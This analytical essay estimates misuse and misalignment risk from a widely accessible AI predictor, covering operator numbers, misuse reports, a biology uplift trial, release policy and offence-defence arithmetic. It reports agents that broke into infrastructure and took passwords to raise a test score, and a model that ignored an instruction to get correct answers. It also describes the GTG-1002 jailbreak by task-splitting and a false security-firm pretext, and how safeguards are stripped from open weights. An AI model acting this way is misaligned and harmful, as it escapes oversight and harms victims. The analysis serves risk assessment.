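The agents in July were trying to get a better test score. They took passwords and a limited amount of private data, and no one has suggested that they were close to killing anybody. We can't use this breach to estimate m, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, without knowing how often agents break out this way and how often a breakout would end in catastrophe.

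The first number is hard to get even for July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and about 700 joined the attack. But the agents were copies of a few models and read one another's messages, so it isn't clear whether to count 700 failures or one. The investigators looked mainly at a single week and did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to search training data, partly to find out how often similar incidents happened there.

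The rate also depends heavily on the safeguards around the agents. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It later found that, in the same kind of test, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. These are OpenAI's assessments of its own products, made with hindsight.

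If p is one in a million, cutting m from 0.1 to 0.001 would lower the number of extra operators needed to cancel the design's benefit from about 105,000 to about 1,000. The breach doesn't show which value of m is closer, and more capable agents might get past safeguards that would have stopped the ones in July.

A predictor could still pose some of the same danger. A scaffold with the goal "get a passing score on this test" might also break into another company's servers. That harm would come from a careless operator and a badly worded goal, so it would count towards p instead of m.

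### From 1.2 billion users to N

ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI figures in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. More than 100 million people pay for it, up from 50 million in February, according to a Bloomberg report that the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarised in *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026).

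If all 1.2 billion chatbot users were operators, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, we would expect about 1,200 catastrophes, or ten a month. This isn't happening, partly because today's chatbots are less capable than the predictor LawZero has in mind, but mainly because very few users could cause a catastrophe even with excellent advice.

Starting an epidemic would require a laboratory, materials, practical skill and months of unnoticed work. Righetti's higher estimate of how many people could do this assumes that AI systems teach laboratory skills. Even that estimate is only about one person for every 1,200 weekly ChatGPT users, and many of the people counted may never use ChatGPT.

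The number of capable operators, N, is larger for harms that require only a computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and a lone political activist who hacked many victims in campaigns that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. It concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Most of these attacks are thefts, so their expected number matters more than the chance that at least one occurs.

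A count of paying customers can also leave out operators who use stolen access keys. The activist in Anthropic's report used stolen keys, and a group of extortionists stole a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. By contrast, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board add nothing to N, because they all ran under one company.

The number of operators, N, would depend on the particular predictor, and its developer could keep it small. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in about two months, which shows how quickly a general-purpose AI product can spread when its developer wants as many users as possible.

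### What misuse looks like now

For p, AI developers' reports contain much more evidence about how well attempts at harm succeed than about how many operators would attempt harm.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

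The human operators chose the targets and built a program that ran Claude Code with little supervision. They told the model that it worked for a security firm and was testing defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

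Much of this would also apply to a predictor. The attackers supplied the goal and the program around the model, as an operator with a private scaffold would. They also split the attack into innocent-looking pieces, which a limit on each separate answer can miss. Claude sometimes hindered the attack by inventing passwords or presenting public information as secrets it had found. A predictor with accurate probabilities would make fewer such errors, so this obstacle would probably be smaller.

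A predictor cannot run commands, so attackers would need a scaffold that could. The people behind GTG-1002 built their own. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, attack programs that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, now provide much of the same structure. This makes it less likely that most malicious operators would give up before they had a working scaffold. They might only have to connect the predictor, and an ordinary language model to propose actions, to existing code.

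The 2026 report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse and conventional weapons. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than twenty organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware whenever they did. According to the Florida broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

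None of this gives a value for p. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That count leaves out everyone Anthropic missed, and one person may have had several accounts.

Most of these attackers also had no reason to want a catastrophe, because extortionists need victims who can pay and spies want information. Their success suggests that AI can make attempts at serious harm more likely to succeed, but it is very weak evidence of how many people would try to kill thousands of strangers.

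### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology comes from an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

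The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. At growing cells, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

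The AI models seem to have helped a little, mostly with getting started. A later statistical analysis, which pooled results from all the tasks, estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. The mid-2025 models helped these beginners much less than the predictor helped the saboteur with ten plans in the earlier example, where it made success almost ten times as likely.

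But too few people finished for the trial to settle much. If AI had really doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, an experiment with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. People may get better at using AI, and models have improved. Unlike a real attacker, though, participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials without arousing suspicion or join the tasks into one project.

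An accurate predictor might remove one of the reasons people failed. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. A predictor would help less with skills that people learn by watching and practising, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

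The people in the trial were also beginners, so its results are weak evidence about operators who already run a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can get more out of an AI model because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer.

### Forecasts and past attacks

In a companion study before the trial, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both figures were too high. The forecasters also overestimated the benefit of AI, which they expected to more than double the success rate.

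This is a reason to be careful with forecasts of human-caused epidemics, which are much harder to test. In Righetti's study of small-scale bioterrorism, the expert reviewers and forecasters thought that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

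Over ten years, those two figures come to about 3 and 14 percent. The increase of about 11 percentage points is close to the entire misalignment risk of 0.1 in the earlier examples. Both sets of forecasters were thinking mainly about AI systems that give advice, but a predictor could also be used that way.

Righetti's model gives a rough value for p. If AI taught laboratory skills, the average capable person's chance of starting an epidemic would be roughly one in nine million over a decade. With m at 0.1, it would take about a million extra operators of that kind to cancel the benefit of removing misalignment, which is about as many as would exist under the model. At the ends of Righetti's range, with the number of capable people unchanged, it could take as few as about 75,000 or as many as about seven million.

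Past attacks give some indication of how many people try. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) searched the Global Terrorism Database for attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They found 33, which killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one attack in Oregon in 1984, when members of a religious group contaminated salad bars with salmonella to keep people away from a local election.

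One attack every eighteen months or so, in a world of billions, suggests that very few people try, but it is a poor guide to how many would try with better tools. The database covers terrorism, so it can miss ordinary crimes and plots that never reached an attack. Some people who want to do serious harm may have ignored biology because they knew they would fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had money and trained scientists, and it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin before turning to nerve agent. Those attempts killed no one, partly because of technical mistakes that good advice might have corrected.

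### Predictors that scientists already use

Biologists and chemists have used narrow, non-agentic predictors for years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence and gives a confidence score for each part. It takes no actions, and the scientist decides how to use the prediction. Other models estimate how a mutation will affect a gene, whether a molecule is toxic or what a chemical reaction will produce.

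Their developers have chosen very different rules for access:

| Model | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shape of proteins | Anyone can download it |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules | Non-commercial users through a website; academics can apply for the parameters |
| Evo 2 | Predicts the effects of mutations and generates DNA sequences | Anyone can download it; its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data |
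| ESM3 | Predicts and designs proteins | Anyone can download a small version for non-commercial use, trained without data on viruses and some toxins; larger versions run on the company's service |
| IBM RXN | Predicts the products of chemical reactions | Anyone who registers on a website |

An operator's purpose can change what a model is useful for. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reversed the goal of a model that had favoured safe molecules, and it proposed large numbers of toxic ones.

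Many thousands of scientists use these models, and no one has publicly linked any of them to a mass-casualty attack, which is somewhat reassuring. But users can ask each model only one kind of question, and they need training to know which question to ask and what to do with the answer. Turning a toxic molecule's design into a weapon also takes much more work. A general predictor could help with every stage of a project, so the good record of narrow models is weak evidence about its risk.

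### Why a clean record says little

Suppose a developer gives a predictor to N operators, nothing terrible happens for a year, and the developer wants to know how large p could still be. Here p is the chance that one operator causes the disaster in a year. If the operators are independent, the chance of a clean year is (1 − p)^N. A common convention is to rule out any p that would have made the clean year less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

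(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/N, or three in a million for a million operators.

That sounds reassuring until one works out the risk for the following year. With p at the upper bound, the chance of another clean year is again 5 percent, so the chance of a disaster is 95 percent. Adding operators doesn't help. A clean year with a billion operators would push the bound on p down to three in a billion, but there would be a billion people to multiply it by. What helps is more years:

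| Clean years in a row | Upper bound on p with a million operators | Chance of disaster next year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 10 | 0.3 in a million | 26% |
| 50 | 0.06 in a million | 6% |

It would take about 300 clean years to bring the last column down to 1 percent.

A best guess at the risk would be lower than the upper bound. If someone started by treating every yearly chance of disaster from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, they would estimate the chance at one in three after one year without a disaster, and one in twelve after ten. Most people would start with a much lower figure, because no such disaster happened in the decades before AI. Their confidence would come from that earlier history, and one disaster-free year with the predictor would add little.

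None of the 33 biological attacks became a catastrophe. By the same rule, the chance that such an attack becomes one could still be as high as about 9 percent, even if all 33 had been serious attempts to cause one, which many were not.

The calculation also assumes that next year will be like last year, with no more operators. A more capable version of the predictor would restart the count of clean years, because those years were evidence about the old version. ChatGPT, for example, has been available since November 2022, but the models behind it have changed many times.

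Failed and partial attempts can be more informative than the absence of disasters. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine people finished the core sequence, too few to compare the groups, but the people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. A provider that sees every question could count how many people start working toward something dangerous, and how far they get, long before anyone succeeds. It could not count people who run a copy of the predictor on private computers, because it would not see their questions.

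## Who decides how many operators get access, and what limits work?

A developer decides who can use its predictor, but it can't keep the total number of operators low if another developer releases something comparable. The most permissive developer then determines how many operators there are. Most of today's limits depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers, so they stop working once anyone can download it. Controls on the materials a harmful plan needs would still work, and legal liability would partly work.

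### Release is a unilateralist situation too

Suppose five developers have predictors of about the same quality. Four of them give access to 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 customers. The fifth publishes its model's parameters, and a million people have the hardware and skill to run them. The number of operators, N, is then about a million. If the other four developers shut down their services, N would fall by only about 5 percent.

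The fifth developer only has to be more optimistic than the others, not reckless. So the unilateralist's curse can occur twice, first among the developers who decide how many operators there will be, and then among the operators.

To see how much the developers' decision matters, suppose that publishing would be a mistake (V* = −1), that developers' errors follow the bell curve of the original model, and that publishing would raise N from a thousand to a million. In the table, p stays at one in a million.

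| Who decides about release | Chance of release | Chance of a disaster from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| A single developer | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| A majority vote of the five | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The predictor and the operators are the same in every row.

AI developers already differed in 2023 over how widely to release their models. DeepMind kept Chinchilla private, OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use GPT-4 and Claude 2 only through their own services, and Meta published the parameters of Llama 2. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release had done more good than harm so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". One of their main reasons was that nobody can undo a release. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected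 version, but it can't make anyone switch, and people who exploit the flaw have a reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues didn't expect all developers to hold back voluntarily, so they wanted governments to step in with liability law, licences and fines. Two years later, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still found no common standard for deciding when to publish a model. It says that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation".

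Leaving the decision to national law recreates the problem between governments, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, this created an opening for Chinese competitors.

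National rules can also miss open models, the releases that could raise N the most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. The developers it covers already control access to their models.

### The restricted releases of 2026

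In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write complete programs to exploit them. The company withheld it from commercial release and gave it to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

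Anthropic later offered one model in two versions, Fable 5 with safeguards against cyber misuse and Mythos 5 without them. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. This lets Anthropic give many operators access for ordinary work while far fewer could use the model to attack software, provided Fable 5's safeguards work.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the company was preparing a "trusted access" programme, after its models' success rate in hacking contests rose from 27 to 76 percent in three months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by June 2026 OpenAI had made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive.

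OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, but said it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A count of operators on launch day would therefore soon be too low.

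The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, restricted its model GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. In August it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the parameters while it strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. After selected security partners tested the model, Z.ai published the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. Z.ai can still verify users of its own service, but not people who run the model themselves.

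On one test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports these figures from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, well below the newer Mythos 5 at 78.0 percent. Still, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview had kept roughly that model's level of ability out of general circulation for less than five months.

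If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, a slightly weaker model would have taken its place. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had already outperformed Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, in cyber tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One careful developer can make the best downloadable model weaker, but it probably can't reduce the number of people who can download a similar one.

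### How long does a restriction last?

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by finding the earliest closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects several such measurements. Another set comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

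| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's 2026 figure comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to get their best performance.

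The October figure is for GLM-5.3 on a different set of tests. So the table shows that the cyber lag has stayed under a year, but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

The number of operators, N, could rise once when a model's parameters are released and again when a smaller model catches up. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, but people can rent the hardware, and outside companies also host open-weight models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less.

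These lags are for chatbots and agents, and a predictor built like Scientist AI might take longer to copy. But someone with a harmful goal doesn't need a copy of the predictor if an equally capable open-weight agent is available. An agent could also bring back the risk of misalignment. A minor example comes from a test in which the security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised. The model repeatedly did so anyway to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

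### What a few months are worth

Suppose a developer limits its predictor to a thousand operators, and four months later a rival gives an equally good one to a million. If each operator's chance p of causing a disaster is one in a million per decade, spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of a disaster in that decade is about 62 percent. It would have been 63 percent if the first developer had published immediately, and 61 percent if the rival had taken seven months instead of four.

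Delay helps much more if people use the time to make p smaller. If four months of work by defenders halved p for the rest of the decade, the chance of a disaster would fall to about 38 percent. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing, and AISI also describes the lag as a period for defenders to prepare. The benefit depends on how much defenders can fix in that time, which differs between areas. Four months may be enough to repair a web browser but is probably too short to prepare a country's hospitals for a new virus.

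A developer can use the same arithmetic to justify publishing. If it expects a rival to publish in four months anyway, its own release seems to add only one percentage point to the risk. If every developer reasons this way, they all publish. But if five developers each kept to a thousand operators for the whole decade, the risk would be about half a percent. A developer's estimate of the risk its release adds depends on what it expects the others to do, so restraint is easier if they can make a binding agreement.

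### Comparing the limits

A limit can reduce the number of operators, keep out the most dangerous ones, or make each operator less likely to cause a disaster.

| Limit | Lowers N? | Removes the riskiest operators? | Lowers p? | Still works after release of the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with monitoring | Yes, for uses that the host reliably blocks | Yes, if the host detects and bans them | Yes | No |
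| Identity checks | Slightly | Some of them | Slightly, by discouraging misuse | No |
| Tiers for vetted users | Yes, for the most dangerous uses | Many of them | Not for those admitted | No |
| Joint approval | Yes | No, but they need an accomplice | Yes | No |
| Controls on materials and services | No | Some of them | Yes | Yes |
| Legal liability | Only if it deters developers from publishing | No | Yes, for people with something to lose | Partly |

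### Access through a host

With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own computers, and customers send it questions. The developer can record the questions, refuse some of them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The developer can also track the total risk from one customer's questions.

The Scientist AI guardrail, which withholds answers that would raise the risk of harm too much, constrains only operators who must use the predictor through its host. Someone who steals the parameters can run the predictor without the guardrail, and an employee of the host with direct access might do the same. A customer whose question is blocked can also try another company's model. LawZero could therefore run its own service perfectly and still have no control over most of the world's operators.

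Suppose a million customers use a host whose monitoring stops nine out of ten attempts at a disaster. The average probability that a customer causes one falls from one in a million to one in ten million, and the total risk falls from 0.63 to about 0.10. If the parameters leak and the same million people run private copies, the total risk returns to 0.63.

Safeguards trained into a model don't prevent this. AISI notes that people with the parameters can often easily reverse training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and other techniques might work on Claude. But Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's parameters directly, which made the model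 refuse less often while still performing most of its normal tasks.

Well-meaning operators can remove safeguards too. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people accidentally weakened an AI model's safety training by training it further for their own purposes. In terms of the original model of the unilateralist's curse, such operators might never have judged the change worthwhile, because they didn't know they were making it.

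### Identity checks and vetting

An identity check makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, and it lets investigators trace an attack. It can also keep out people with a known record of serious crime. How much this screening reduces the risk depends on how many of the dangerous people have such a record.

In an earlier example, ten dangerous operators among 100,000 accounted for almost all of a risk of 0.097. If a check caught eight of the ten, the risk would fall to about 0.02. But if the check also rejected 5 percent of the others, it would turn away about 5,000 harmless people, most of whom would have a legitimate complaint.

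Identity checks can fail. The activist in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report used stolen access keys, so a check on the owner of the key would have approved the wrong person. The people behind the GTG-1002 spying campaign told Claude they worked for a security firm. An identity check might have exposed that claim, but a state can set up a real firm to pass the check.

Under vetting, the host assumes that nobody needs the most dangerous functions and admits only those who show a good reason, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This can reduce the number of operators with access to those functions from millions to perhaps hundreds, while leaving everything else widely available. Mistaken rejections also do less harm to the public, because rejected applicants can still use the ordinary version.

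Each operator who passes vetting is likely to be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because it has skills, equipment and a model with fewer safeguards. If vetting admits 100 organisations and each is 50 times as likely as an ordinary operator to cause a disaster, together they add as much risk as 5,000 ordinary operators. Vetting is also better at detecting bad intentions than bad judgement. A respected laboratory that overestimates the value of a risky experiment would probably pass, and the unilateralist's curse is mainly about well-meaning operators who make that kind of mistake.

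The number of organisations admitted to a programme is a lower limit on N, because one organisation can add many operators. A bank could add 2,000 if it let each of its 2,000 security staff use the model without supervision.

### Joint approval and its price

A host could require several people to approve a dangerous use. This directly addresses the unilateralist's curse because no one can go ahead alone, but it also lets any one of them block a good use.

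The table uses the same bell-curve errors as before, and the approvers judge independently. A harmful project has V* = −1, and a good one has V* = +1.

| Approval needed from | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 16% | 16% |
| 2 people, both must agree | 2.5% | 29% |
| 3 people, all must agree | 0.4% | 40% |
| 3 people, any two must agree | 7% | 7% |

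Requiring two approvers to agree cuts the chance of approving a harmful project from one in six to one in forty, but it also rejects almost a third of good projects. Requiring two out of three to agree makes both errors less likely than relying on a single approver. Requiring everyone to agree makes sense when the harm would be far greater than the benefit, as with an experiment that could start an epidemic. For most medical research, the benefits lost under that rule would probably outweigh the harm prevented.

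Joint approval within each laboratory doesn't remove the problem between laboratories. If twenty laboratories could each carry out the harmful project and each needed two approvers, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 40 percent, compared with 97 percent for twenty people acting alone. A single panel covering all twenty laboratories would reduce it to 2.5 percent, but the panel's mistakes and private interests would then affect all of them. A member from a rival company might reject a good project to protect that company's sales.

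The calculation also assumes that the approvers make independent errors. If both rely on the same forecast from the same predictor, the second approver may add little. A host could ask that approver to reach a judgement before seeing the forecast, or choose someone who knows about a different part of the problem.

Joint approval works differently against saboteurs. A well-meaning colleague will not approve obvious sabotage, so a saboteur needs an accomplice or a convincing lie. If one person in 100,000 were a saboteur and the host paired people at random, only about one pair in ten billion would consist of two saboteurs. The host should therefore choose the approvers, because saboteurs who chose their own could choose accomplices.

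These limits work only if operators can't bypass the approval process. An operator with a private copy of the model can query it without a second person's approval.

### Controls on materials and services

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, usually from a company that makes it to order. If the company checks the order and the customer, good advice from a predictor isn't enough to carry out the plan. These checks lower p without changing the number of operators, and they work whichever model the customer used.

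In the simplified version of Sandberg and Nelson's model, 32 of the 100,000 weak actors would complete a five-step plan if all of them tried. A control on materials that adds one more step of the same difficulty reduces that number to about six, but reduces the expected number of successes among the ten strong actors only from 5.9 to 5.3. Such controls can therefore undo some of the help that a predictor gives to people with few resources, but they do much less against a government laboratory that can make its own DNA.

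DNA suppliers face a version of the developers' problem. If ten companies sell DNA and nine check their orders carefully, an attacker can look for the tenth. A screening rule therefore has to cover nearly every supplier in every country that ships DNA abroad. This is difficult, but governments can inspect suppliers' premises and deliveries, whereas copies of a model's parameters can move between private computers unnoticed.

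For cyberattacks there is little to control, because an attacker needs only a computer. The closest equivalent is to repair software before anyone exploits it, as the defenders in Project Glasswing did. Repairs can also help attackers, because anyone can read a published correction to the code and work out what was wrong, while users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published corrections into working attacks before the updates reached users, for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by sending out updates sooner after publishing corrections, which would help no matter who was using the model.

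### Legal liability

Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause. Of the three operators who released a gene drive in the earlier example, it would most affect the herbicide manufacturer, which expected the harm to fall on others. The charity might also check more carefully if it could lose its savings. Liability would do little to deter the saboteur, who wants the damage and doesn't expect to stand trial.

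Operators remain liable after a model is released, wherever they run it. But it becomes harder to prove who did what, because no host has a record of the questions. Licence terms are harder to enforce for the same reason. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military uses.

Liability for developers could work earlier, by discouraging them from publishing a dangerous model. Fewer developers would then be willing to release, which would lower the chance of N jumping to a million. But liability deters a developer only if it expects to pay, and a large enough disaster would exceed its assets. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can cover only 1 percent of it, and if everyone dies there is no lawsuit at all. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers far too little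 reason to be careful about extreme disasters. A licence or a compulsory safety test avoids this problem because it applies before release, but a developer in a country with neither can still publish the parameters for everyone.

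## Could wider access make the predictor safer?

Wide release gives the predictor to people who repair software, develop vaccines and investigate crimes, as well as people who want to cause harm. If the defenders' work makes each dangerous operator less likely to succeed, p falls as N rises, and the total risk could fall too. Advocates of wide access also argue that a predictor controlled by a few people is dangerous in itself, and that restricting it leaves society poorer and less prepared.

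### How fast p would have to fall

If each of N operators independently has a small probability p of misusing the predictor, the risk that at least one does is about 1 − e^(−Np). If p falls as c/N, where c is a constant, the risk stays near 1 − e^(−c) however many operators there are. Wider access therefore reduces the total risk only if p falls faster than 1/N.

Suppose a developer expands access from 100,000 operators to a million. If p is one in a million, the risk before the expansion is 0.095. The table shows the risk at a million operators.

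| What happens to p | Risk with a million operators |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.63 |
| Falls by half | 0.39 |
| Falls to a tenth | 0.095 |
| Falls to a hundredth | 0.01 |

Even if defenders halve p, the risk quadruples. To keep the risk from rising, they would have to stop nine out of ten attacks that would have worked before. The same condition applies to harms that can happen many times, because the expected number of disasters is Np.

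The average p can also fall because newcomers are less dangerous than the people who already had access. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, the average p falls by about a third as the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but it would have to fall by more than 90 percent to keep the risk constant.

### When defence catches up

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. If each finds 10, the defender will probably have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine for the attacker to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25 left. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine,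 and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

So extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, because small armies leave gaps in the front line and large enough armies fill them. The defender eventually wins if it can hold any point it fully covers and has enough resources to cover every point.

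Missile defence probably doesn't work this way. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80 percent of interceptors hit, two missiles out of ten get through, and 200 out of a thousand. To stop them all, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

A similar calculation applies to the operators of a predictor. Suppose p would be one in a million without defenders, and one operator in 10,000 is a defender with a 10 percent chance of finding and repairing any given weakness. With N operators, the chance that no defender repairs it is 0.9^(N/10,000), so we multiply p by that factor. The last column adds the assumption that one attack in 20 uses a weakness nobody can repair.

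| Operators (N) | Risk with no defenders | Every weakness repairable | One attack in 20 unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.00003 | 0.05 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

If defenders can repair everything, the risk peaks at about 95,000 operators and then falls almost to zero as more are added. This is the best case for wide access, but even here a half-open release could be the most dangerous kind. If even a few attacks are unstoppable, p eventually stops falling while N keeps growing, and the risk rises again.

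A shared predictor might help defenders further. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they think automated tools could make this more common. If everyone asks the same predictor where a program is weak, attackers and defenders get similar lists of flaws. But their model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, when in reality attackers can still use it until someone repairs it.

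### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

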